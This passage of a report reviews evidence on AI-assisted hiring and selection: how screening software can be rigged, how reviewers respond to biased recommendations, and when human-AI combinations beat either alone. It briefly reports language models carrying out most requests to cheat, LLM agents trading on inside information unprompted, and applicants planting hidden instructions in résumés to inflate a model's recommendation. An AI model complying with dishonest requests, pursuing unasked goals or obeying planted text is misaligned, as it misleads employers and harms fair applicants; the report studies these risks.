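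The results were different when people gave instructions in ordinary language. In the die task, they asked for cheating about a quarter of the time and showed no clear tendency to ask a machine for more of it than a person. But the machines complied much more often. Across the die task and a second task about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

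Warnings helped, but general reminders about honesty worked less well than an explicit ban on the specific behaviour, placed right after the user's instructions. An employer who wants to cheat is unlikely to add such a ban. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may refuse more or less often. The stakes in the die task were also tiny compared with those in hiring or transplant decisions.

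Still, the results suggest how an employer might end up with something like the iTutorGroup rule without writing it. Few managers would type "reject women over 55", but more might ask for staff with low health-insurance costs, and a model could meet that target by rejecting older people. An investigator would then find no age limit in the settings.

The law may even give companies a reason to keep their spokespeople uninformed. Teichman and colleagues describe a test that some US courts apply in securities fraud cases, under which a company is liable for a false statement only if the official who made it knew it was false or was reckless in not knowing. An employer could similarly give reviewers a tool without explaining its aims, and later say truthfully that none of them meant to discriminate.

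#### Advisers with a hidden rule

Wilson and Caliskan tested what happens when an AI system's recommendations follow a rule that its users don't know about. More than 500 people chose candidates for one of 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. In the biased versions, the system recommended candidates based only on race.

The adviser's hidden rule moved participants' choices by about 40 percentage points in whichever direction the experimenters set it. Without recommendations, participants picked mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time and mostly non-white candidates 50.7% of the time. When the adviser favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, participants picked mostly white candidates 90.4% of the time. When it favoured non-white candidates instead, they picked mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time.

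That is a very large effect, but the unbiased adviser in the same experiment chose at random among equally qualified candidates. If the candidates were equally good, participants had little reason to resist the advice. They would probably follow it less often if it favored a clearly worse candidate. Unlike a language model, the simulated system couldn't argue or change tactics when someone disagreed.

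A model might also develop a goal that nobody gave it. Köbis and colleagues cite research in which language-model agents seeking profit traded on inside information without being told to. A recruiting model rewarded for filling posts quickly could in principle learn to oversell candidates, also without being told to.

### Text that applicants write for the machine

Applicants can also manipulate the system. Some put instructions for a language model in their résumés and try to hide them from human readers. If this works, the reviewer receives an inflated recommendation even though nobody at the company or the vendor has tampered with the software.

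Planting text in an application differs from having a language model polish a résumé, which may also raise an applicant's chances but needn't mislead anyone. An employer can make planted text easier to catch by showing reviewers exactly what the model received, instead of only the model's summary.

### What a reviewer can notice

A person who reviews one file at a time can catch some of these manipulations if she has the original documents and time to read them, but others leave no evidence in any file she sees.

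| Manipulation | What the reviewer sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects older applicants | Only the younger applicants | The settings, or test applications that differ only in age |
| Vendor pads the list of flagged candidates | Some weak candidates | The vendor's detailed scores |
| Summary leaves out important facts | A fair-sounding summary | The full application |
| A doctor reports treatment that never happened | A plausible urgency score | The original medical records |
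| Applicant plants text for the model | A surprisingly strong recommendation | The exact text the model received |
| A vague goal leads a model to avoid one group | Ordinary-looking recommendations | Selection rates across the whole pool |

Patterns across a pool are especially hard to spot from individual files. Suppose 40% of equally suitable applicants are women, but someone has rigged the software to produce a shortlist that is only 30% women. A reviewer who receives 20 shortlisted files at random will see about six women instead of eight. She would see six or fewer about a quarter of the time even if the software had not been rigged, so she has little reason to be suspicious. An auditor with the whole shortlist of 500 would count 150 women instead of about 200, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

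The auditor would still not know whether the gap came from manipulation, error or unintended bias. To find out, she would need to see the system's design, including its settings, its target variable and any instructions to a language model. A fixed age limit is easy to read, but with a trained model or a language model she would also have to run test applications, because the settings may not show how it treats people.

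Outcomes help if the employer collects them for the right people. Interviewing recommended candidates can show that a vendor is recommending too many unsuitable ones. To find good candidates that the software has hidden, the employer could interview a random sample of the people it would otherwise reject. If 10% of those people are suitable, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one suitable candidate. A few such mistakes are normal, so the employer would have to check whether they mostly affect one group, or candidates whom somebody had a reason to exclude.

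No reviewer uncovered any of the main cases by noticing something odd in an ordinary file. An applicant who changed her date of birth exposed the alleged rule at iTutorGroup, an anonymous tip exposed the Göttingen surgeon, and two lecturers reported the admissions program at St George's. These cases may make reviewers seem less effective than they are, because a reviewer who catches a problem early can fix it without leaving a court record or causing a scandal.

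Even an audit with full access can fail if the manipulator also keeps the records. In some of the German lung programmes, auditors found signs that someone had blacked out or altered the original documents, and one centre no longer had the originals for several patients. Its copies had gaps, and the auditors could not confirm from them how ill those patients had been. An auditor in that position needs a record kept by someone else, such as a laboratory's own copy of the blood results.

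## What reviewers do when a recommendation is biased

Independent fairness audits of hiring software are very rare (Wilson, Sim et al., *No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025), so employers often depend on reviewers to correct a recommendation that favours one group. Three studies have measured what reviewers do with such recommendations, and the results look contradictory. Online participants copied biased advice almost exactly. HR and banking professionals mostly disregarded the advice, although it still shifted their choices. Recruiters at Jobindex, the Danish job portal, contacted a more balanced set of candidates than their software recommended.

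### When the candidates are equally good

In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section, an adviser's hidden racial rule moved people's choices by about 40 percentage points. The 528 participants lived in the United States and did not need hiring experience. Each screened applicants for four jobs, either all high-status, such as construction manager, or all low-status, such as housekeeper. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview.

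Two of the candidates were white men, two were men from one other group (black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth candidate was obviously unqualified. Names and entries such as treasurer of a Black Student Union signalled race. Other people had already rated the four qualified candidates' work histories as about equally good. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two from one racial group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two places.

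The table shows how often the advice favoured the white candidates and how often participants gave them two of the three places. The moderately pro-white advice favoured white candidates as often as three real language models did when ranking résumés for the same jobs. Moderate advice in the opposite direction favoured the other group equally often. Severe advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

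| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: choices | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severely favours white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely favours the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

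Participants' choices did not differ significantly from the advice when it was moderately biased. They resisted severely biased advice a little, by 9 to 15 percentage points, and the group it favoured made almost no difference. The results for moderately biased advice are less certain, because three of the eight comparisons between it and no advice or balanced advice were not statistically significant.

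These percentages measure how often a group got two of the three places. They differ from selection rates because even someone who followed severe advice perfectly had to give one place to the other group. If white candidates get two places 90% of the time, participants choose on average 1.9 of the two white candidates and 1.1 of the two others. The selection rates are then 95% and 55%, which gives a ratio of 0.58, close to the lowest possible ratio of 0.5. The moderate advice, modelled on real software, produced a ratio of about 0.71 for high-status jobs. Without advice the ratio was about 1.

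Participants were choosing between equally good candidates, and they earned a flat $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, so they had no financial reason to question the advice. The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show what people do with advice that is plainly wrong. Participants chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials, so some of them can't have been reading very carefully. The researchers excluded those trials and others with an error in the advice, which left 1,526. The vacancy without advice always came first, so people may have relied on the advice later partly because they were tired.

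Having a low opinion of the advice did little to protect participants from its bias. Those who called it poor still chose non-white candidates for high-status jobs much more often when it severely favoured them. Those who called it unimportant barely changed their choices when severely biased advice fitted racial stereotypes, such as by favouring white candidates for high-status jobs, but changed them by 49% on average when it went against the stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to resist a familiar kind of bias. This analysis was exploratory, so its findings need a separate test.

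They also tested a possible remedy, the implicit association test, which some employers use in bias training. It times how quickly people sort words and pictures to measure, for instance, whether they associate high status more readily with white people than with black people. Participants who took the test before choosing candidates made less stereotyped choices, by up to 13% according to the paper's summary. The order of the tasks interacted significantly with job status, but none of the pairwise comparisons behind the 13% figure was significant. Participants' scores on the test also did not predict their choices. Employers would need better evidence before relying on the test to protect applicants.

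### Advice that professionals mostly ignored

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a study that the European Commission's research centre ran in Germany and Italy. Reviewers had a financial incentive to choose well.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up sets of four small numbers for five minutes. They used the results to train two models that predicted who would score in the top 30%. Both models used age, education, income and an "interview score" based on a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. One also used sex and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers tried to correct this by reweighting the training data but couldn't protect both attributes at once, so they left sex and nationality out of the other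 model.

Blinding cut accuracy from 0.913 to 0.845. A model that rejected everyone would have scored about 0.7, so the loss was substantial. The first two figures may be too high because the researchers did not test the finished models on a separate set of people. A parallel lending experiment, in which applicants decided how much of a loan to repay, produced a similar drop.

Then 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some had no software, some had the blinded model and some had the unblinded one. They saw each applicant's sex, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had actually done. The researchers told participants that relying on the unblinded model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed a grade for each characteristic, so a man might get two plus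 signs for being male.

Reviewers followed neither model closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following the software. They followed the blinded model no more than the unblinded one and did not rate it as fairer. How much reviewers said they relied on the software had no significant relation to how often they followed it, so asking them would not have helped an auditor.

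The advice still influenced their choices. Without software, reviewers slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. This preference disappeared among reviewers who used the blinded model. The conference paper reports that reviewers who used the unblinded model were biased against women. In the team's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the summary also describes a bias against women, but the detailed results describe only a weaker preference for women. In both versions, the unblinded model shifted choices towards men and against Italians.

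Reviewers also acted on their own preferences. Asked beforehand which applicants they would favour, 60% said Germans and 51% said men, and only 17% called sex irrelevant. Those who expressed stronger preferences acted on them more often. German reviewers still favoured German applicants when they had the blinded model.

Fair software could help a prejudiced reviewer discriminate more precisely, according to an argument that Gaudeul and colleagues take from a 2023 paper by T. A. Khan. For example, a reviewer might hire a man unless the woman seems at least two points better. Suppose the woman's true quality is 7 and the man's is 6. Without the software, the reviewer misjudges them as 8 and 5 and hires the woman. With accurate scores from an unbiased model, the reviewer sees a gap of only one point and hires the man.

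The experiment found no sign of this. Reviewers' preferences had about the same influence with either model as with none, so the effects of the advice and the preferences roughly added together. But the argument assumes that reviewers believe the model's figures, and these reviewers followed the advice only 55% of the time, so the experiment is a weak test of the argument.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The result also counts against relying on a fair model alone, since reviewers could reintroduce their own preferences. In 13 follow-up interviews, professionals tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override recommendations.

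### Recruiters who could search for themselves

The most encouraging figures come from recruiters' ordinary work at Jobindex. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs. For 37,070 of them, recruiters looked through the software's recommendations and then usually searched for more candidates. For the other 21,695, they skipped the recommendations and searched on their own. The table gives the selection-rate ratios for women relative to men.

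| Candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Software's top recommendations, jobs where recruiters used the list | 0.710 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list: total | 0.854 |
| – found on the list | 0.791 |
| – found in later searches | 0.876 |

For each job, the "top" recommendations are the first n names on the list, where n is the number of people recruiters contacted. They show what would have happened if the software had contacted people by itself.

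Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software together produced the fairest results. The difference between using the list and skipping it is 0.854 − 0.813, or 0.041. (The paper's text gives 0.063, which is the difference between the last figure in the table and 0.813.) But recruiters decided for each job whether to use the list, often based on the industry and how hard the job looked, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed from the start.

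The software's own lists suggest that the jobs where recruiters used the list differed from those where they skipped it. If the software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 where recruiters used the list and 0.699 overall, the ratio must have been roughly 0.68 where recruiters skipped it. So before any recruiter had made a choice, women were doing better by about 0.03 in the jobs where recruiters used the list. The same calculation for the full lists of 100 candidates gives a gap of nearly 0.05. Differences between the jobs could plausibly explain most or all of the 0.041.

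A comparison within the same jobs is more convincing, because the choice of jobs can't explain the difference. Where recruiters used the list, the ratio rose from 0.710 for the top recommendations to 0.791 for the people they contacted from it. Recruiters seem to have corrected part of the software's imbalance, though the group they chose from the list was still less balanced than the group they found by searching.

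It is unclear how the recruiters did this, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and sex from them. They may have guessed some candidates' sex from other details and tried to balance the list. Kaya and Bogers also suggest that the software learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs. If so, it may have preserved a bias that recruiters no longer shared once CVs were masked. Differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation between jobs.

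The ratios are also weaker evidence about fairness than they seem, because they don't show who got the jobs and because Kaya and Bogers counted every CV available online as qualified when calculating the overall figures. If Jobindex advertises more jobs for electricians than for nurses, recruiters will contact men more often even if they treat every suitable candidate alike. Breaking the results down by type of job helps, and men still had the advantage in 74 of 87 categories. Women supplied almost two-thirds of the CVs in childcare, but recruiters contacted them at only 0.73 times the men's rate. The ratio for executive posts was 1.39, in women's favour.

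### Why the three studies disagree

The studies differed in almost everything that might affect how a reviewer responds to advice.

| | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues | Kaya and Bogers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Online participants | HR and banking professionals | Working recruiters |
| Time | Four minutes per vacancy | 5 to 30 minutes for the whole hiring session | Varied, with less in busy periods |
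| Incentive | Flat fee | Pay based on a chosen applicant's results | Ordinary work, with feedback on candidates' replies |
| Visible attributes | Race, through names and clubs | Sex and nationality, stated openly | Names, photographs and sex hidden |
| Candidates | Equally qualified | Varied | Varied |
| Options | Three of five | One of two | Over 180,000 CVs |

How often reviewers follow a biased recommendation probably depends heavily on how closely matched the candidates are. Suppose a reviewer compares candidates in pairs and adds one point to the score of whichever one the software recommends. Before she adds that point, the gaps between the paired candidates' scores follow a bell curve centered on zero. If the standard deviation of the gaps is one point, the recommended candidate wins 84% of the time. If it is eight points, the figure is 55%. The same one-point boost could therefore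 make reviewers appear almost completely obedient to the software in one experiment and indifferent to it in another.

Many real shortlists contain close calls, so the finding for equally qualified candidates is still worrying. When 50 similar applicants compete for one post, biased advice may decide who gets it, even if the reviewers would never accept an unsuitable person just because the software recommended them.

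Another likely reason is that recruiters at Jobindex could abandon the list and search for candidates themselves, while participants in the online experiment could choose only from the five people on the screen. The ratios in the table imply that roughly three-quarters of the people the recruiters contacted came from their own searches. The Jobindex result is therefore a poor guide for an employer whose software rejects most applicants before anyone sees them.

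Money doesn't explain much about whether reviewers follow a recommendation. The online participants earned a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to think hard, but the professionals had a financial reason to follow the advice and mostly didn't. They may have trusted their own judgment of who would do well, although their unaided choices were no better than random. Disclosure doesn't explain much either, since telling professionals which model was biased did not make them follow it less than the fair one.

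Who the reviewers are may also matter. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task in which an AI system sometimes gave wrong advice. When the task was easy, cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The task did not involve selecting people, but the gap is a reason not to treat online participants as stand-ins for trained staff. Automation bias also appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

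A large field experiment supports the view that experienced reviewers with full files are harder to sway. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, produced by one of two similarly accurate models chosen at random. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, but applicants had about the same chance of admission whether officers saw the higher score or the lower one.

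The officers also had essays, references and background information, and the university did not use the score as a cut-off. Lee and colleagues conclude that officers treated the score as one input among many. However, the experiment tested arbitrary differences between models, not bias against a group. If both models had underrated the same applicants, comparing them would not have shown whether the officers corrected for it. A reviewer who pays little attention to a score also misses any useful information in it, including signs of her own bias.

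### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also accept advice about one group more readily than advice about another. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc examined this selective following in three experiments with 605 to 1,345 participants each, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, which counts against simple automation bias. But there was also evidence that they followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes. That pattern may not hold for working officials.

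Agreement rates alone can't establish that reviewers follow advice selectively. Suppose two reviewers choose between equally good men and women. Without advice, one picks the man 55% of the time and the other picks him 45% of the time. Advice favouring men raises both rates by five percentage points, to 60% and 50%. The reviewer who already preferred men appears to follow the advice more, but it influenced both reviewers equally.

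In the European study, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that reviewers followed the unblinded model more often when it shared their preferences. But advice and preferences roughly added together in their data, and that addition alone could produce the pattern. The longer report does say that the model shifted male reviewers towards men more than it shifted female reviewers, which simple addition would not produce. For nationality, it gives conflicting accounts of whether the model influenced Germans or Italians more.

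Selective following can also be reasonable. A reviewer has some reason to be more confident when the software's recommendation matches her view, particularly if she formed that view before seeing the recommendation. This becomes a problem when a stereotype has shaped her view, because the match then seems to confirm it.

A few selective overrides can bias the outcome even when the model's recommendations are fair. Suppose software recommends 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 equally suitable applicants from group B. The reviewer selects ten applicants from A whom the software rejected and turns down five from B whom it recommended. She has overridden only 15 of 200 recommendations, and each override might look defensible on its own. But she has selected 60 people from A and 45 from B, so B's selection rate is 0.75 times A's.

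An overall override rate of 7.5% would hide this, so the employer has to count rescues and rejections separately for each group. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, similarly recommends checking whether reviewers defer to the software more for some groups than for others. It also recommends comparing people who work alone, people who see only a prediction, and people who see a prediction and the evidence behind it.

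Reviewers ought to override more often for a group that the software misjudges, so unequal override rates don't prove prejudice. An employer could separate the two explanations by giving reviewers test files that have the same recommendation and differ only in the applicant's group.

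## When a combined judgment is more accurate than either alone

An override can make a selection fairer but less accurate, so its effect on accuracy has to be tested separately. An employer can have the reviewer and the software score applicants separately and average the scores with a formula, or it can show the reviewer the software's recommendation and let her make the final decision. Most human-in-the-loop arrangements let the reviewer decide, but there is much stronger evidence that averaging the scores improves accuracy.

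### Averaging two scores

Imagine that every applicant has a true level of suitability, which the software and the reviewer each estimate with some error. Neither is too high or too low on average. The standard deviation of the errors is 1 point for the software and 1.5 points for the reviewer. If the formula gives the reviewer's score a weight of w and the software's score a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

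(1 − w)² × 1² + w² × 1.5² + 2w(1 − w) × r × 1 × 1.5

where r is the correlation between the two errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. The software alone has a variance of 1, so averaging helps only if it gets the variance below 1.

| Correlation of errors | Variance, equal average | Variance, best weighting | Reviewer's weight in the best weighting |
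|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 26% |
| 0.6 | 1.26 | 0.99 | 7% |

At a correlation of 0.2, an equal average is barely more accurate than the software alone because it gives too much weight to the reviewer, who is less accurate. The best weighting reduces the typical error by about 10%. At 0.6, an equal average is clearly less accurate than the software alone, and even the best weighting adds almost no accuracy.

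The reviewer's score can improve the result as long as the correlation between her errors and the software's is below the software's error divided by hers, which is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Above that, giving her score any positive weight makes the result worse. A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can therefore still improve the decision if her mistakes differ enough from the software's.

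A person who sees the software's score first is likely to repeat its mistakes. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the results of the experiment with 27 radiologists mentioned in the opening section. When the software's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The researchers made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than real software would be wrong, so these figures don't show how often such errors happen in practice. A clinician's input can also influence a language model's recommendations, as the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates.

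Averaging does little to reduce a bias that the software and the reviewer share. If both score women five points too low, any average of their scores will also be five points too low. If only the software does, an average that gives the reviewer's score a 26% weight will still be 3.7 points too low for women.

### Giving a person the last word

In a yes-or-no decision, an override is right exactly when the recommendation was wrong. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

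Take software that is right in 80 of 100 cases. The reviewer overrides it in 20, and 8 of those overrides are right. She has fixed 8 mistakes and spoiled 12 correct recommendations, so the final decisions are right in 76 cases. In general, if the software is right in a share a of cases, the reviewer overrides a share k, and a share q of her overrides are right, the final accuracy is

a + k(2q − 1)

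The 20 cases this reviewer picked included eight of the software's mistakes, compared with about four in a random 20. She is better than chance at spotting errors, but she still makes the decisions worse.

Better software makes a reviewer's task harder because it leaves fewer mistakes to find. If the software were right in 95 of 100 cases, a reviewer who was twice as good as chance at finding its mistakes would be right in only 10% of her overrides. With 20 overrides, she would lower accuracy from 95% to 79%. Averaging her scores with the software's would do less harm, since her doubts would only move a score up or down a little.

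An employer needs outcome data to find out whether its reviewers are above or below the halfway mark, and the field studies in the next section show how hard that data is to get.

### Formulas against experts in hiring and admissions

A formula can also combine different pieces of information about one applicant, such as a test score and an interview rating. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies to compare formulas with experts who made the same predictions by judgment. The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with what happened later.

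| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Students' grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and often had more information about the applicants than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues attribute the gap partly to inconsistency. An expert might give more weight to past achievements for one candidate and to the interview for another, and such adjustments usually add more error than insight. Earlier research found that a formula built from an expert's own average weights predicts better than the expert does.

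The samples are fairly small, with 2,263 workers and 889 students on the formula side, and some of the studies date from the 1940s. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for formulas fitted to small samples, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. In one study of 38 students, the faculty's ratings predicted better than the formula, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.54. Still, the overall results favour formulas, which fits Dawes's finding that even crude formulas beat experts' intuition. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of predictions about health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

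Kuncel and colleagues found no evidence in the literature for the claim, made by defenders of expert judgment, that a person can adapt when a job changes but a formula can't. They also note that formulas of this kind keep most of their accuracy when the ideal weights shift. That may be less reassuring for jobs that AI is now changing quickly, but an expert who notices a change can alter the formula's weights for everyone, which applies her insight consistently.

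Interviewers are still useful, because people supplied many of the formulas' inputs, including interview ratings and scores for practical exercises. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at gathering information and worse at combining it. A later article for managers, *In hiring, algorithms beat instinct* (Kuncel, Klieger and Ones, 2014), recommended using an algorithm to narrow the field before anyone makes the final choice. Few organisations combine information by rule, according to *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020).

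### Weighting judgments by confidence

With a fixed weight, a reviewer's judgment counts the same whether she is sure or has only a hunch. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested a formula that takes confidence into account. They showed 171 neuroscience experts pairs of research abstracts, one real and one with altered results, and asked them to pick the real one and rate their confidence. Three Llama 2 language models did the same task. Each model chose the version it scored as more predictable text, and the size of the difference between the two scores served as its confidence.

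The formula turns each judgment into a number that is positive for the first answer and negative for the second, and farther from zero when the judge is more confident. It multiplies each number by a weight learned from past cases and adds the results to get a total, t. The probability that the first answer is right is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

For hiring, the weights might be 0.05 for the software and 0.03 for the reviewer, on a confidence scale of 0 to 100. Suppose the software rates an applicant as suitable with a confidence of 30, and the reviewer rates the applicant as unsuitable with a confidence of 90. The total is 0.05 × 30 − 0.03 × 90 = −1.2, which gives a 23% chance that the applicant is suitable. If the software's confidence were 80, the total would be 1.3 and the chance 79%. The reviewer's judgment can outweigh the software's when her confidence is high and the software's is low, and she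 never has to decide how much to trust the software.

Yáñez and colleagues found that adding an expert improved all seven possible combinations of three models, even though the experts were slightly less accurate than the models. Adding an expert helps only if experts and models are each right more often when they are more confident, and if the two tend to make mistakes on different cases. The researchers deliberately chose models that were not far ahead of the experts, and they expect the benefit to shrink as models improve.

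The formula would also be harder to use in hiring than in picking abstracts. It learns its weights from cases with known answers, which an employer has only for the people it hired. A reviewer who knows how the formula works could also report a confidence of 100 whenever she wanted her choice to prevail.

### Experiments with earlier AI systems

Results are much less favourable when a person sees the machine's advice and then decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a substantial gain, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone,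 the people or the AI.

That average combines gains and losses. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI when the AI was better. The same difference appears between two tasks from one set of experiments, which had the same kind of participants, the same screen design and equally accurate AI.

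| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The experiments did not test this directly, but participants who got 55% right on their own, when guessing would give about 50%, had little basis for choosing which recommendations to reject.

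Accuracy also depends on who makes the final decision. A person who is more accurate than the AI can ignore most of its advice without losing accuracy, but a less accurate person has to defer to it most of the time just to match it. Formulas generally predict job performance better than experts do, so a reviewer who makes the final hiring decision will often be less accurate than the AI.

These findings are about earlier systems, mostly built before chatbots became common. The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) reanalyzes all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 papers included any condition with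 such feedback.

Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, the combinations did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of human or AI alone. With both, they did 0.30 better, although that estimate rests on 24 results and is compatible with no gain. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether it was good. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could account for the pattern.

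Even if feedback helps, most selection decisions provide very little of it. A recruiter may wait a year to learn how a new employee performs. An employer could partly make up for this by training reviewers on old cases with known results.

### Trials with newer models

In their 2026 update on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues again found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but not better than the stronger of the two alone. Across 54 experiments, the combinations scored 0.35 standard deviations below AI alone, or 0.20 below excluding eight unusual experiments. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this comparison was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

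Trials with doctors mostly follow the same pattern. Sánchez describes one by Goh and others in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have gained so little because they wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not measure this.

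*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarises two later trials in which doctors did better with AI. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it, but took longer. In a 2026 trial on diagnosis, doctors improved whether they got the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Neither trial showed that doctors with AI beat AI alone. Better average results can also come with new errors, as Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) say in the title of their study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

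The clearest evidence of synergy comes from people chatting with an AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and a small Llama model alone got 39%. After accounting for question difficulty and people's ability, they estimate that chatting with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and chatting with Llama raised it by 16. People working with GPT-4o were more accurate than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

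Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed AI advice with explanations and could not reply. They did better than people working alone only on questions the AI got right, and worse on every question it got wrong.

A reviewer who sees a score or a ranked list is much more like the people who received fixed advice. Letting her question a language model about an applicant might help, but questions about an applicant's future performance, unlike exam questions, have no agreed answers that she can check by reasoning. A longer conversation would also give a model built to mislead her more chances to do so.

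In Riedl and Weidmann's study, the people who did best alone were not always those who did best with AI. The highest estimated correlation between the two abilities was 0.64, so an employer choosing reviewers should test them with the software they will use.

### What the Swedish mammography trial can establish

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the largest trial in this area, which involved nearly 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists detect suspicious findings. Two radiologists read the mammograms scored 10, and one read the rest.

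| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Sánchez. This is strong evidence of augmentation, and it comes from real patients rather than written cases.

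The trial can't establish synergy because no group used AI alone. The software by itself might have detected 76% of the cancers with the same specificity, in which case the radiologists added something, or 84%, in which case they overruled it on cancers it had caught. The 80.5% is compatible with both. The trial also tested the arrangement as a whole, so it doesn't separate the benefit of helping radiologists detect cancers from the benefit of sending the riskiest mammograms to two people.

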